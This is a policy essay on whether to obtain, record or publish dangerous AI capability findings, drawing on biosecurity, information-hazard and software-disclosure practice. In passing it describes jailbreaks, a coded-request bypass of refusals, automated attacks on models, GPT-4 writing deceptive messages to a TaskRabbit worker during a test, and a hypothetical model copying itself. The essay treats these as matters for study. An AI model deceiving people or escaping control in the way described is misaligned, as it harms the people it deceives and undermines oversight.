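# Weighing Third-Party Hazard Against the Value of Knowing Dangerous AI Capabilities

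## What a dangerous capability finding is and how it can harm outsiders

People who test AI systems for safety sometimes discover that a system can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. Such a discovery is called a *capability finding*, and the tests that produce it are *dangerous-capability evaluations*. Developers, government institutes and outside research groups run these tests on skills like breaking into computer networks or helping to build weapons. Defenders and governments need the results to know what to guard against. *Misusers*, the people, groups or states that would use an AI system or a finding to do harm, can sometimes use the same results. Their victims would be *third parties*, who neither chose to run the test nor agreed to the risk. An evaluator therefore has to judge whether a finding is worth obtaining, recording or sharing when third parties bear part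 of the risk.

A 2025 biology trial gives an idea of what such a finding looks like. The group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them either large language models (the systems behind products such as ChatGPT) or the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to complete hands-on tasks modelled on part of the work of producing a virus. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Some readers concluded that the barrier was tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice in the lab. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were too weak.

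Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, starting with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the language-model group with getting this step right, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had carried a workable plan into the laboratory. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56, so poor laboratory skills seem to explain less of the failure than the original count suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, since the people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, the models had frequently given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

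So an evaluator has learned that current models can give a beginner sound advice at a stage where older ones misled him. Nobody has yet repeated the trial with the newer models, so it is not known whether more beginners would now finish. Even so, the finding gives a reason to reconsider both to a government that had been relying on the tacit-knowledge barrier and to a misuser who had dismissed chatbots as unhelpful.

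### Where findings come from

Most findings come from benchmarks, expert red-teaming or controlled trials with human participants. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Software can often run all of it, so it is cheap to run and lets evaluators compare models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that such tests span a wide range of difficulty, so that evaluators can see a model approaching a danger threshold before it crosses it.

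A benchmark measures a model's answers, but not whether a person could act on them. Zhang and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models do increasingly well on biology benchmarks but that "it remains unclear whether they uplift novice users" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Silicon meets DNA*). Six months later, the gap between benchmark scores and what users can do with a model's help was still wide enough for Turner (2026) to devote most of a preprint to it, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

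In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous capabilities. They follow up promising answers, rephrase refused questions, and try the model with extra tools. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, for example, red-teamers tested its skill at cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Much of this work is *elicitation*, which means using prompting, extra training or added software to bring out the most a model can do. Without enough elicitation, a test may underestimate the model. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could make it perform significantly better. Red-teaming can also overestimate what a novice could do with a model, because an expert can recognise wrong answers and work around them, which a novice cannot do.

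A controlled trial addresses that problem directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without the AI system. The difference between the groups is the system's effect on what people achieve. This method comes closest to answering the question about misuse, but it is slow. By the time Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis, the models in the Active Site trial were more than a year out of date.

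Besides their headline results, benchmarks produce question sets, red teams produce techniques, and trials produce transcripts of beginners getting help.

### Information hazards

The danger in such material is usually called an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk that arises from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that could do harm or help someone to do it. Because the information must be true, the definition excludes false alarms and hoaxes, which cause harm in other ways. A finding that is kept secret still counts, because it may get out.

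Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by what it is that travels, and four of his types matter for AI testing.

- **Data hazard.** Specific data create the risk. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI testing the obvious case is a benchmark's question set with expert answers attached, since somebody else could train a model on it.
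- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is enough, without the details. A one-line announcement that a model had carried out a complete cyberattack unaided would tell a capable group that the attempt is worth making. Shevlane and colleagues fear that results of this sort could spur new weapons programmes, and they repeat an old remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible.
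- **Attention hazard.** The information is already public, and pointing to it still raises the risk. There are countless ways to do harm, and a misuser has to search among them. A report that singles out one long-published method as the one chatbots explain best would shorten the search without adding a single new fact about the method.
- **Template hazard.** Someone copies a way of doing things. Bostrom is less exact here; he has in mind processes, organisational structures and role models. An AI case would be a red team's account of how it divided a job between the model, some software tools and human checkers. A misuser could copy the arrangement even if the team had blacked out every line of model output.

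In one historical example of an attention hazard, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). Concealment can have the same effect, Bostrom warns, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

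Bostrom catalogued these harms but deliberately left aside how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of information. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it.

### Dual-use research of concern

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from the life sciences, where scientists and officials have argued about dangerous results for decades. *Dual-use research* is legitimate research whose products can be used for good or harm. A great deal of biology fits that description, so officials defined a narrower category, *dual-use research of concern* (DURC).

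The fullest recent definition is in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). It covers life sciences research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be anticipated to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that could be used for harm "with no, or only minor, modification". The resulting threat to public health, agriculture, the environment, materiel or national security must be significant. An outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, even if they are not confident it will occur. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

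The modification test concerns how much work it would take to cause injury with a result. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the preparedness office of the U.S. health department, preserves the wording of the 2012 policy, which covered research that someone could "directly" misapply. The later phrase specifies how much modification a result may need and still count as dangerous.

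Some cases are easy to classify when the test is applied to AI. Nobody can hurt anyone with a bare benchmark percentage, while a set of prompts that reliably gets a model past its refusals can be used without modification. Cases are harder when "minor" depends on who is making the modification, because a change that takes a state laboratory an afternoon may be impossible for a novice. If the novice can ask an AI system to make the change, more modifications count as minor.

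U.S. federal policy no longer defines DURC. In July 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 rules with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous and could have serious consequences for society. Those consequences can include an information hazard. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern", so questioning a chatbot as a test would not ordinarily be banned.

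The older test is still used outside government. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, uses it to define an "information hazard of concern". The paper also covers AI in biology and has not been peer reviewed.

### How outsiders come to harm

The familiar risk is that misusers learn from a published finding. The headline result is often less useful to them than the materials behind it. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution over elicitation techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. A misuser who obtains one of these techniques doesn't have to do that work.

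Dangerous findings can get out through theft or leaks even if nobody decides to share them. Bostrom calls this an *enemy hazard*, in which an opponent grows stronger by obtaining information. His example is military research that spies steal or that leaks in some other way, so that a country ends up fighting its own inventions. An AI evaluator's files carry the same risk, and the most dangerous item in them may be a model that researchers deliberately trained to be dangerous in order to study it. Where producing such a model took original research, Shevlane and colleagues compare the work to gain-of-function experiments in virology and suggest that it may need very high security. Better security and having less to steal both reduce the danger from theft, but redacting the published paper does not. This is one reason to treat not looking, not recording and not telling as separate choices.

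The test itself can also harm outsiders, even if the evaluator publishes nothing and no information reaches anyone who would misuse it. When the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, evaluated GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The more ordinary risk is that a test distresses people like that worker. In an extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers could end with the model doing so.

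### The objection to a single line from openness to secrecy

Lewis and colleagues, a group of biosecurity researchers from Oxford and Johns Hopkins, think it is misleading to place a finding on a single line between full publication and full secrecy. The RAND framework still uses an openness-secrecy axis and aims to strike a balance along it.

Their main reason is that the right degree of openness depends on who might use the information as well as on the information itself. If the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, evaluators can share an easily discovered fact widely, because those misusers know it already or soon will, and defenders gain. Publicising the same fact becomes risky when there are many misusers and most are unskilled, since many of them would never have discovered it on their own. A finding that a chatbot can get beginners past a planning step carries this risk,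 though it offers a state weapons programme almost nothing.

Secrecy can also cause harm. In 2013 researchers reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence on the ground that no antitoxin existed, and the journal agreed. This kept the sequence from people who might misuse it, but also from most of the laboratories that might have developed a treatment. It also made a mistaken alarm harder to correct. When other laboratories did obtain strains, their results contradicted the original reports, both on how different the toxin was and on whether existing antitoxins worked against it.

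Publishing a dangerous finding and withholding it can both put outsiders at risk. In 2011 two teams showed that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Publishing the details helps anyone who wants to make such a virus, but withholding them makes it harder for people who monitor wild strains to watch for the same mutations, which increases the risk from the natural virus.

These arguments are convincing against the idea that the content of a finding fixes how open to be about it. They are weaker against drawing a line at all, because an evaluator still has to decide how much of any one document to show any one reader. Lewis and colleagues recommend looking for options "intermediate between complete transparency and opacity", and advise disclosing in whatever way most disadvantages plausible bad actors relative to good ones. That might mean checking who receives the details,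 or not spelling out a misuse that specialists could infer for themselves. AI developers have begun to try something similar. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and then published its conclusions. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* listed the review as the first of its kind.

### Four criteria

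If a finding's position on a line does not decide the matter, an evaluator needs other criteria. *Counterfactual availability* is how easily and how soon others would have the finding if this evaluator did not produce or share it. *Marginal uplift* is how much the finding would raise a misuser's chance of success, or the harm done, above a stated baseline, such as what internet search or existing models already allow. *Defensive and governance value* is what defenders, developers and governments could do only with the finding. The last criterion, which the principles of Lewis and colleagues do not directly address, is who bears the risk, who benefits, and whether the people exposed had any say.

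## Would others learn it anyway?

An evaluator who wants to publish a dangerous finding often argues that others would learn it anyway, so publication adds little to the risk. People use this argument to make three different claims: that the finding is already public, that anyone could reproduce it with available tools, or that others will soon discover it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the others are false.

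A recent search for software flaws shows the difference. In October 2026, OpenAI set an automated system to work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the cloud. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the system built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each of which would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. Somebody therefore already knew about the other 360.

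For those 360, OpenAI had a good case that it was adding little. For the rest, it could not claim that anyone could reproduce the result with the same tool, because in November it released the model only to a small group of vetted customers. It could only predict whether others would soon find the same flaws by other means. In a sample of 166 exploits from the run, OpenAI's researchers also counted ten techniques that neither they nor the outside specialists they consulted had seen before. These techniques were harder to find than the flaws themselves, and OpenAI left the technical details out of its post. A single test can therefore yield some findings that are already public and others that may take anyone else years to reach.

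Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, a person who finds a flaw should keep it off public mailing lists, with two separate exceptions: flaws that are already public, and flaws that are trivial to discover, for instance with a scanning tool that anybody could run again.

Anyone can claim that others could reproduce a finding, but the claim is hard to check. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) describes a dispute over such a claim. In June 2026 the U.S. government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed that a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's refusals, had prompted the order. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws were relatively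 simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. There was no agreed way to settle this. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the models' safeguards.

Anthropic then drafted a scale for rating such jailbreaks, on which a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with equivalent surrounding software and no additional expert input. These conditions are useful well beyond jailbreaks, because people who say that anyone could do something often mean anyone with the same training as them.

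### Measuring availability in time

All three claims are ultimately about how long a given person would have to wait for the finding if this evaluator kept quiet. If the finding is public, the wait is roughly the time it takes to look it up. If anyone could reproduce it, the wait is the time it takes somebody to think of trying and then do the work. If others will soon discover it, the wait is the forecast time until they do.

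On this view, a disclosure is responsible only for misuse that happens before the misuser would have learned the technique anyway. If he would have had it in March and publication gives it to him in January, the disclosure is responsible for what he does with it in those two months. Even so short a period can matter a great deal when the possible harm is a pandemic, because even a small chance that somebody starts one in the extra two months counts seriously against publishing.

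The same discount applies to the benefit, which people who use the argument tend to forget. If others would have found the technique by March, defenders might have learned of it in March too, and publication in January gains them only two months. A little algebra makes the consequence clear. Suppose that misusers who have the finding do harm at a steady rate of *h* per month, and that defenders who have it prevent harm at a rate of *b* per month. Without publication, misusers would get the finding after *M* months and defenders after *D* months. Publication gives it to both at once, so its net value is roughly

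*b* × *D* − *h* × *M*.

When both groups would have learned at the same time, *D* equals *M*, and whether publishing does net good or net harm depends only on whether *b* is larger than *h*. With invented values of 2 for *b* and 3 for *h*, publishing now does a net 12 units of harm if everyone would have learned in a year. If everyone would have learned in a month, it does only 1 unit of harm, but it is still the wrong choice.

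Whether others would learn the finding anyway reverses the verdict only when the two groups would learn it at different times. If misusers would learn it in a month and defenders in a year, then at the same rates, publishing now produces 24 units of benefit and 3 of harm. A company might be in this position if it discovers that criminals are close to finding a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. If defenders would instead learn it in a month and misusers in a year, publishing now produces 2 units of benefit and 36 of harm.

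Real rates are not this steady. Defenders may take months to build anything from what they learn, and some burdens of publication, such as the hours maintainers spend reading reports, don't shrink when the lead time is shorter. But the model shows why an appeal to availability is incomplete unless the evaluator says who would have learned anyway and when.

This question also explains why software security usually relies on embargoes. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, and everybody keeps quiet until there is a fix. Defenders learn of the flaw immediately, while misusers learn of it no sooner than they would have anyway. This works if misusers would need longer to find the flaw than maintainers need to fix it. Waiting gains nothing once a flaw is public, so the Linux kernel's developers release fixes for publicly known flaws immediately. For other flaws, they will hold back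 a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, so that large users can prepare.

*M* also varies between misusers. Lewis and colleagues distinguish skilled misusers from unskilled ones. For an easily found fact, a skilled group's wait is close to zero. The wait is indefinite for unskilled people who would never have found the fact, and if it was the step they were missing, everything they go on to do with it is attributable to publication.

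Lewis and colleagues also advise evaluators to forecast the hazard, since information can become more dangerous as the techniques for using it get cheaper. After its Linux run, OpenAI forecast that within a few years even less capable models may be able to turn a disclosed flaw into a working exploit. If so, a bare description of a flaw, which today mostly helps people who can already write exploits, will help many more people.

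### How often people find the same flaw twice

Software flaws are the best-measured case of independent discovery, but two studies from 2017 gave very different rates. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined about 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers, from a stock a private group had built up over 14 years. They estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of such a stock in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,000 flaws in web browsers, Android and other software. They estimated that 15% to 20% were found by at least two parties within a year.

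If the rates held steady, outsiders would take about twelve years to rediscover half of a stock at RAND's rate, and three to four years at the other rate.

Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws the researchers could see. A group that keeps exploits for its own use has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. Herr and his colleagues counted flaws that software makers knew about, often because researchers hoping for a reward had searched the same popular products with similar tools. The two studies also identified rediscovery differently. RAND compared a private stock with public disclosures, while Herr and his colleagues looked for duplicates in the makers' own records. Neither could count people who found a flaw and told nobody, so both rates may be too low for estimating what misusers know, which is what matters most here.

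Maintainers who deal with AI-assisted searches now describe rediscovery within days. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote that different groups were sending in the same flaw before the developers could merge a fix, "just within a few days". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called flaws detected by AI "pretty much by definition not secret", as Tom's Hardware reported. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied to a colleague who was tempted to assume that others could trivially find anything a language model had found, and to stop using embargoes. He pointed to maintainers of Linux and of several programs that run the internet's address system who seemed to agree with the colleague.

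The Linux kernel's developers require anyone who used AI to find a flaw to treat it as public, because such flaws "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", according to the kernel documentation. But they also tell reporters not to publish a *reproducer*, which is code that triggers the flaw. Publishing that code could cause harm even when several people already know that the flaw exists.

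Maintainers see every flaw that two people report but can't recognise a flaw that only one person will ever find, so their experience makes rediscovery look more universal than it is. The few available figures are well below 100%. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that roughly 30% of reported Linux security flaws were duplicates, according to The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. In OpenAI's run, 360 of the 948 flaws (38%) were already known when OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days: maintainers had patched 61 in the main kernel, and people were publicly reporting and discussing the other 299.

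These numbers don't show that rediscovery has risen from the 2017 rates of 6% or 20% to 38%, because OpenAI measured overlap at a single moment, and the other people may have found their flaws at any time before it. But 62% of the flaws were new, which is a reason not to treat everything that an AI system finds as public. People who kept quiet may have known about some of these, but the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had a stronger model than most other searchers and $1.2 million to spend on running it. The kernel developers' rule seems sensible for flaws that people find with widely available tools, but an embargo is still useful for flaws that only a restricted model has found.

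That protection lasts until others have comparable models, and the search extends beyond American companies. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects.

### How soon anyone can download the capability

How soon others could learn what a model can do depends largely on *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and its developer cannot withdraw it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

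If these estimates are right, an evaluator who keeps quiet about a closed model's new skill delays its general availability by perhaps half a year. That is long enough to fix many software flaws but much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. But the estimates are averages, and an open-weight model can catch up on programming while remaining well behind on some specialised laboratory skill. Testing open-weight models on the same task would be better than relying on the average lag, which leaves the evaluator guessing about the specific capability.

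Rival closed models can arrive even faster. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would restrict a model because of its ability to find and exploit flaws. On 30 April the UK institute published results for another developer's model, which scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's. Riegler and colleagues cite this as evidence that restricting one model gains little time against a general class of capability, but accept that it may gain time against particular exploits in particular products.

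OpenAI used the open-weight models that people could already download as its baseline when it decided whether to release gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber operations, because someone who wanted to misuse it could do the same after downloading it. The resulting model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

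This argument is much stronger than just saying that similar models exist, because the researchers tested the dangerous version of their own model against specific alternatives. Its weakness is that nobody can be sure they have elicited everything a model can do. OpenAI itself treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on capability. Better methods would presumably improve the older downloadable models too, but they might not improve every model equally, and nobody could reverse the release after discovering a difference.

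A misuser may also need more than the model. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a very small open-weight model and tested it on a small program in which they had planted nine security flaws. On this program, nearly all the capability came from the software around the model. The full pipeline, which added conventional pattern-matching, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects crashes, found all nine flaws. When they switched off the handcrafted parts and left the model to work largely alone, it triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

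The experiment is narrow, as Riegler and colleagues acknowledge. They had refined the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score means little, and they did not try a larger model, which might have needed less help. But these limitations don't easily explain the contrast between the two set-ups. They also cite work at the other end of the scale, in which changing the software around one fixed model moved its success rate from about 20% to about 80%.

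Evaluators can underestimate or overestimate how available a dangerous capability already is. They may think it is out of general reach because only a restricted model displays it, when a weaker model with good software around it would do as well. Or they may think it is available because the model is free to download, when the misusers they are worried about could not build the software it needs. Riegler and colleagues consider the need to build this software a real barrier for the typical attacker but largely irrelevant for states and organised criminals. They add that such software becomes a commodity once somebody publishes it. Evaluators who say that public tools can reproduce a finding should therefore say which software they used and how much expert work went into it. If they publish that software as proof, they may make the capability available to people who could not have built the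 software themselves.

### Scattered facts and assembled ones

A finding may not be public even when all its parts are. An American court faced this problem in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had worked from public sources and interviews and had never had access to classified documents. The government argued that the result was secret anyway.

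Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public realm, and he thought it might save a medium-sized country time in developing a weapon by helping it avoid some dead ends, though he did not regard it as a do-it-yourself guide. In September a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

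Anyone with a good library might have repeated Morland's work, but only if they knew which facts mattered and how those facts fitted together. Lewis and colleagues suggest that when a misuse requires several pieces of information, revealing one piece is less hazardous the more of the others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. By this standard, an article that supplies the last connection can be more dangerous than any of the secrets it draws on. But the hardest piece may instead be a practical skill, in which case organizing the published facts helps a misuser less than it seems to.

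Hansen wrote in the middle of a famous lawsuit, and the government's attempt to suppress one account of the bomb probably helped to bring out a second. An evaluator who asks when others would learn a detail if he withheld it therefore has to consider how he would withhold it. Publicly refusing to disclose the detail can lead others to it much sooner than quietly leaving it out.

Specialists are also poor judges of what is common knowledge. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a modification of the mousepox virus that made it kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some people feared a similar change might defeat the smallpox vaccine. Another group from the same institution thought the result could have been predicted. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless think the paper provided a large part of what someone would need to attempt this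 with smallpox.

The two judgements are compatible. The other Australian group knew what virologists could have predicted, which reveals little about a misuser who is not a virologist. People who know a result find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and they often work with colleagues who know it too. An evaluator can reduce this bias by giving the question, without the answer, to people with roughly the skills of the misusers he is worried about, and timing them. This takes more work than asking a colleague, but it is a better measure of how easily those misusers could find the answer themselves.

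### When each developer cites the last

The baseline that an evaluator tries to establish also depends on developers' own decisions. Suppose that five developers release models in turn, and each release raises the risk of some attack by 10% over what existing models already allow. Each developer can truthfully say that it added little, but after the fifth release the risk is 61% higher than at the start.

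OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy on severe risks from its models. Version 2, from April 2025, covers the case in which another developer releases a system at either of the policy's two danger levels, "High" or "Critical" capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

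Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The conditions are stricter than critics might expect, but they do not stop the baseline from rising. Staying more protective than a rival keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but still lets it lower its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level. If every careful developer adopted the same provision, all of them could end up only slightly more protective than the least careful company. The requirement not to increase overall risk meaningfully is a stronger protection, though OpenAI makes that assessment itself, after the rival's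 release has already raised the risk.

Rival releases can also affect routine decisions under the framework. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers decide whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The framework's three conditions apply to formally lowering requirements, not to this routine judgement.

OpenAI argues in its defence that if one developer holds back alone, it may protect nobody. A rival's unsafe release can raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve, because a misuser refused by one model can turn to another. This argument is serious because, if the other model really is a substitute, the careful developer loses revenue and honest users lose a useful tool without making potential victims any safer.

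Much depends on whether the rival model really is a substitute, and the usual measurements can make it look less safe than it is. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues aimed 225 automated attacks at each of two models. An automated grader judged that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, had given in to 40% of them. One of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content in any of them. The grader had often counted well-organised refusals as compliance. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the automated figure was 60.9%, and the researcher confirmed usable harmful content in 45.8% of the attacks. This was one person's reading of models that are now out of date, though two other automated graders that scored every response also showed a large gap between the models. A developer that relied on the 40% figure could have concluded that dangerous help was already available from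 Anthropic and relaxed its own safeguards for no reason.

Where the rival model is a true substitute, the argument supports common rules more strongly than it supports lower safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 to work on safety and security, and later said it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI now proposes shared standards so that developers who take more precautions do not fall behind, but it has left open how anyone would enforce them.

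## How much more could a misuser do?

A finding may be of little use to a misuser even if they couldn't have got it anywhere else. Marginal uplift is the increase in a misuser's chance of success over the baseline. Evaluators can express it as a difference or a ratio, and the same result can look trivial or alarming depending on which they choose.

Suppose that someone with only an internet connection has a 0.1% chance of carrying out some attack, and that a model raises this to 0.3%. The model triples his chance but adds only 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose that the model also raises his chance of succeeding at another attack from 20% to 30%. This multiplies his chance by only 1.5 but adds 10 percentage points. If equal numbers of people attempt the two attacks and each success does the same harm, the model's help with the second attack causes fifty times as much extra harm.

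For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms. Its example compares heart attacks with shark attacks: if both killed 5% more people, nearly all the extra deaths would come from heart attacks, because they are so much more common.

Differences can mislead too, because a small number sounds like a small risk. The expected extra harm is roughly the number of people who try, times the difference in success rates, times the harm from each success. If 1,000 people try the attack with the 0.1% baseline, a difference of 0.2 percentage points means two more successes, which is a minor harm if the attack is a petty fraud and an enormous one if it is a pandemic. The difference also depends on the difficulty of the task. When almost nobody can finish a task, the difference between people with and without a model will be small even if the model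 is quite useful.

The simplest remedy is to publish both success rates and the number of people tested, so that readers can calculate the difference and the ratio. Readers also need to know the baseline. Developers use several, including human performance, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), so two companies that both report low uplift may not mean the same thing.

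### The model's uplift and the finding's uplift

Uplift figures usually measure how much a model helps a misuser. But someone deciding whether to publish a finding needs to know how much more a misuser could do by learning of the finding, given the models he can already use. A model can give a great deal of uplift while a report about it gives almost none, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose a model that anyone can use raises the chance of success at some attack from 1% to 4%, an uplift of 3 percentage points. If 20% of would-be attackers would have used it anyway, the average chance across all would-be attackers is 1.6%. If a published finding raises that share to 50%, the average rises to 2.5%, so the finding adds 0.9 points. But if 90% would have used the model anyway and the finding raises this to 95%, it adds only 0.15 points. The second estimate seems closer for a popular chatbot,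 which most misusers would probably try without prompting. The finding may also tempt people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack, which increases the number of attempts and is not captured by success rates.

If the developer has not released the model, misusers get no uplift from it unless they steal it. They learn from the report only that such a capability is possible. This is useful to a state that could build or steal a comparable model, but of little immediate use to a person working alone. However, the report will still be available when the model, or another like it, is released. The evaluator therefore has to consider what access misusers will have for as long as the finding stays relevant, not just on the day of publication.

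The balance changes again if the finding includes the elicitation method. Suppose a red team finds a way to prompt the released model that anyone can copy and that raises the attacker's chance from 4% to 8%. Publishing the method could add 4 percentage points, more than the model alone gave him. The method may also work on other models, so an evaluator who developed it on a restricted model cannot assume it is harmless just because misusers cannot reach that model.

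The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, treats warnings and methods differently. It says a company or country may find it in its own interest to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of misuse, so that they can deal with it. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to merely testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". The document does not argue the point at length, but the reason seems fairly clear. People can often act on a warning without knowing exactly how the red team got its result, whereas the method directly increases what a misuser can do.

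Evaluators can't always separate a finding from the method of exploiting it. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who wrote their requests in a simple code, a weakness that researchers discovered only after the system's release. Anyone who learns which code it was knows the method. An evaluator could report only that disguising a request defeats the model's refusals, but a misuser would still learn what kind of attack to try.

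A partial description may also give away more than it used to. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test, built with SecureBio, of whether AI coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited published information. Some developers of such tools hold back details to prevent misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that this protection weakens if agents can fill in the gaps. The same is presumably true of an elicitation method that a red team has described only in outline.

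### When several stages must all succeed

Most serious attacks take several stages, and a failure at any one of them can end the attempt. If there are five stages and success at one doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the five separate chances:

*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄ × *q*₅.

Suppose a misuser must succeed at five stages, with a 90% chance at each of four and a 1% chance at the fifth. His overall chance is about 0.7%. A model that makes one of the easy stages certain multiplies that chance by only 1.11. A model that raises the hard stage, the only serious obstacle, from 1% to 50% multiplies it by fifty, to about 33%.

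If his chance at each of the other four stages is 10% rather than 90%, raising the hard stage from 1% to 50% still multiplies his overall chance of success by fifty, but only from one in a million to one in 20,000. This is why Lewis and colleagues qualify their warning about the hardest missing piece by saying that it helps a misuser less if he also lacks many of the others.

They also advise paying attention to information that can substitute for other resources. Misusers may be short of money, time, equipment or practical skill, and they gain most from information that makes up for what they lack. Good troubleshooting advice, for instance, can partly replace an experienced colleague. It could be decisive for a group without one, but would only save some time for a state laboratory full of specialists. For some weapons, information cannot replace the scarce resource. Lewis and colleagues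 note that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one individual could exploit a flaw in banking software.

The multiplication assumes that a misuser gets one try at each stage. If he can tell that he has failed and can start again, a 10% chance of success per attempt becomes a 65% chance over ten attempts. So a model may help considerably by making failures quicker to spot, even if it doesn't improve any single attempt. Evaluators who test only whether a model gives the right answer on the first try will miss this help.

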